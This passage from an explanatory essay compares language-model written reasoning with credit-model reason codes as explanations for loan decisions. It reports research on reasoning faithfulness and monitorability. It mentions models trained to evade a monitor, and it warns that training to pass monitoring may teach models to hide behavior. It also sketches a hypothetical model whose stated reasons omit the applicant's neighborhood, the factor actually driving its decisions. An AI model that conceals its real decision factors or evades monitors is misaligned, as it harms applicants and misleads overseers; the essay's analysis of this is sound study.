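Early attempts to improve the reasoning changed the instructions rather than the model. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models broke a question into smaller ones and built the final answer from the results. Corrupting the answers to the smaller questions changed the final answer much more often than corrupting ordinary reasoning did. But the models needed relatively little of either kind of text to reach their conclusion, so they may not have relied on it fully.

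A lender could adapt this to deal with omissions. It could ask the model about the delinquency in one conversation and the inquiries in another, leaving the applicant's name and address out of both, and then have the model decide in a final conversation from those answers alone. The model could not then react to her address, although other facts might still hint at where she lives.

Ordinary training for correct answers helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on difficult problems at first made a model disclose hints more often, but the gain leveled off while the model still omitted most of them.

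Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a more direct method that they developed with two colleagues. They reward a model when its reasoning *C* is informative about its output *Y*, as measured by their mutual information:

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The method doesn't need examples of good reasoning or a second model to monitor for bad behavior. Training a model to pass that monitoring is risky because the model may learn to hide the behavior.

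Researchers tested the training on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative, by compressing it, by training the model to evade a monitor, or by further training on artificial documents. The training improved monitoring in all three. In models whose reasoning had not been impaired, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning and strengthened the connection between the reasoning and the final answer.

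This seems to be real progress on whether the answer depends on the text, but it need not fix omissions. Suppose a model refuses half of all applicants, so the uncertainty about its decision is one bit. If its reasoning ends with "her debts are too high" before every refusal and "her debts are manageable" before every approval, a reader can always predict the decision, and the mutual information reaches its maximum of one bit. But the model could still be choosing between those sentences based on the applicant's neighborhood, without mentioning it.

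### How this compares with a credit model

Written reasoning can fail in some of the same ways as reason codes. It can leave out a decisive factor, as the two-reason notice left out high card utilization. Even if it sounds sensible, that isn't evidence that the model used the factors it mentions. Deleting the reasoning to see whether the answer changes is like removing the named factors from a credit file. Either test can miss a cause that the tester didn't think to change.

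Other things are different:

| | Credit model with Shapley values | Language model with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What can affect the decision | A fixed list of inputs | Anything in the application or instructions, including the wording |
| When the explanation appears | After the score | Before the decision |
| Whether the explanation can affect the decision | No | Yes |
| What happens if the lender runs the same file again | The same score | Possibly different reasoning and a different decision |

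The language model does better in the second and third rows. Its written reasoning can help produce the decision, and a tester can check whether it did by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the decision changes. Shapley values play no part in producing the score they explain, and a tester can't run the same check on a reason code because rewording the letter has no effect on the score.

The small model has four inputs and 16 possible files, so a lender can try them all. A written application has no fixed list of inputs, which is a serious disadvantage. The language model might react to a misspelling, the order of the paragraphs or the name of an employer, and nobody can test for a factor without first suspecting it. Restricting the model to a form with a few fields would solve much of this but remove most of the reason for using a language model.

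Variation between runs makes it unclear what the explanation should explain. The small model gives the applicant a score of 9.5 every time, but suppose a language model given the same file refuses her in 70 of 100 runs. Its reasoning cites the delinquency in 40 of those refusals and her high card utilization in the other 30. Each text might be faithful to the run that produced it. Her letter would be based on whichever run the lender happened to use, and it would not mention that the model would have approved her in 30 of the 100 runs.
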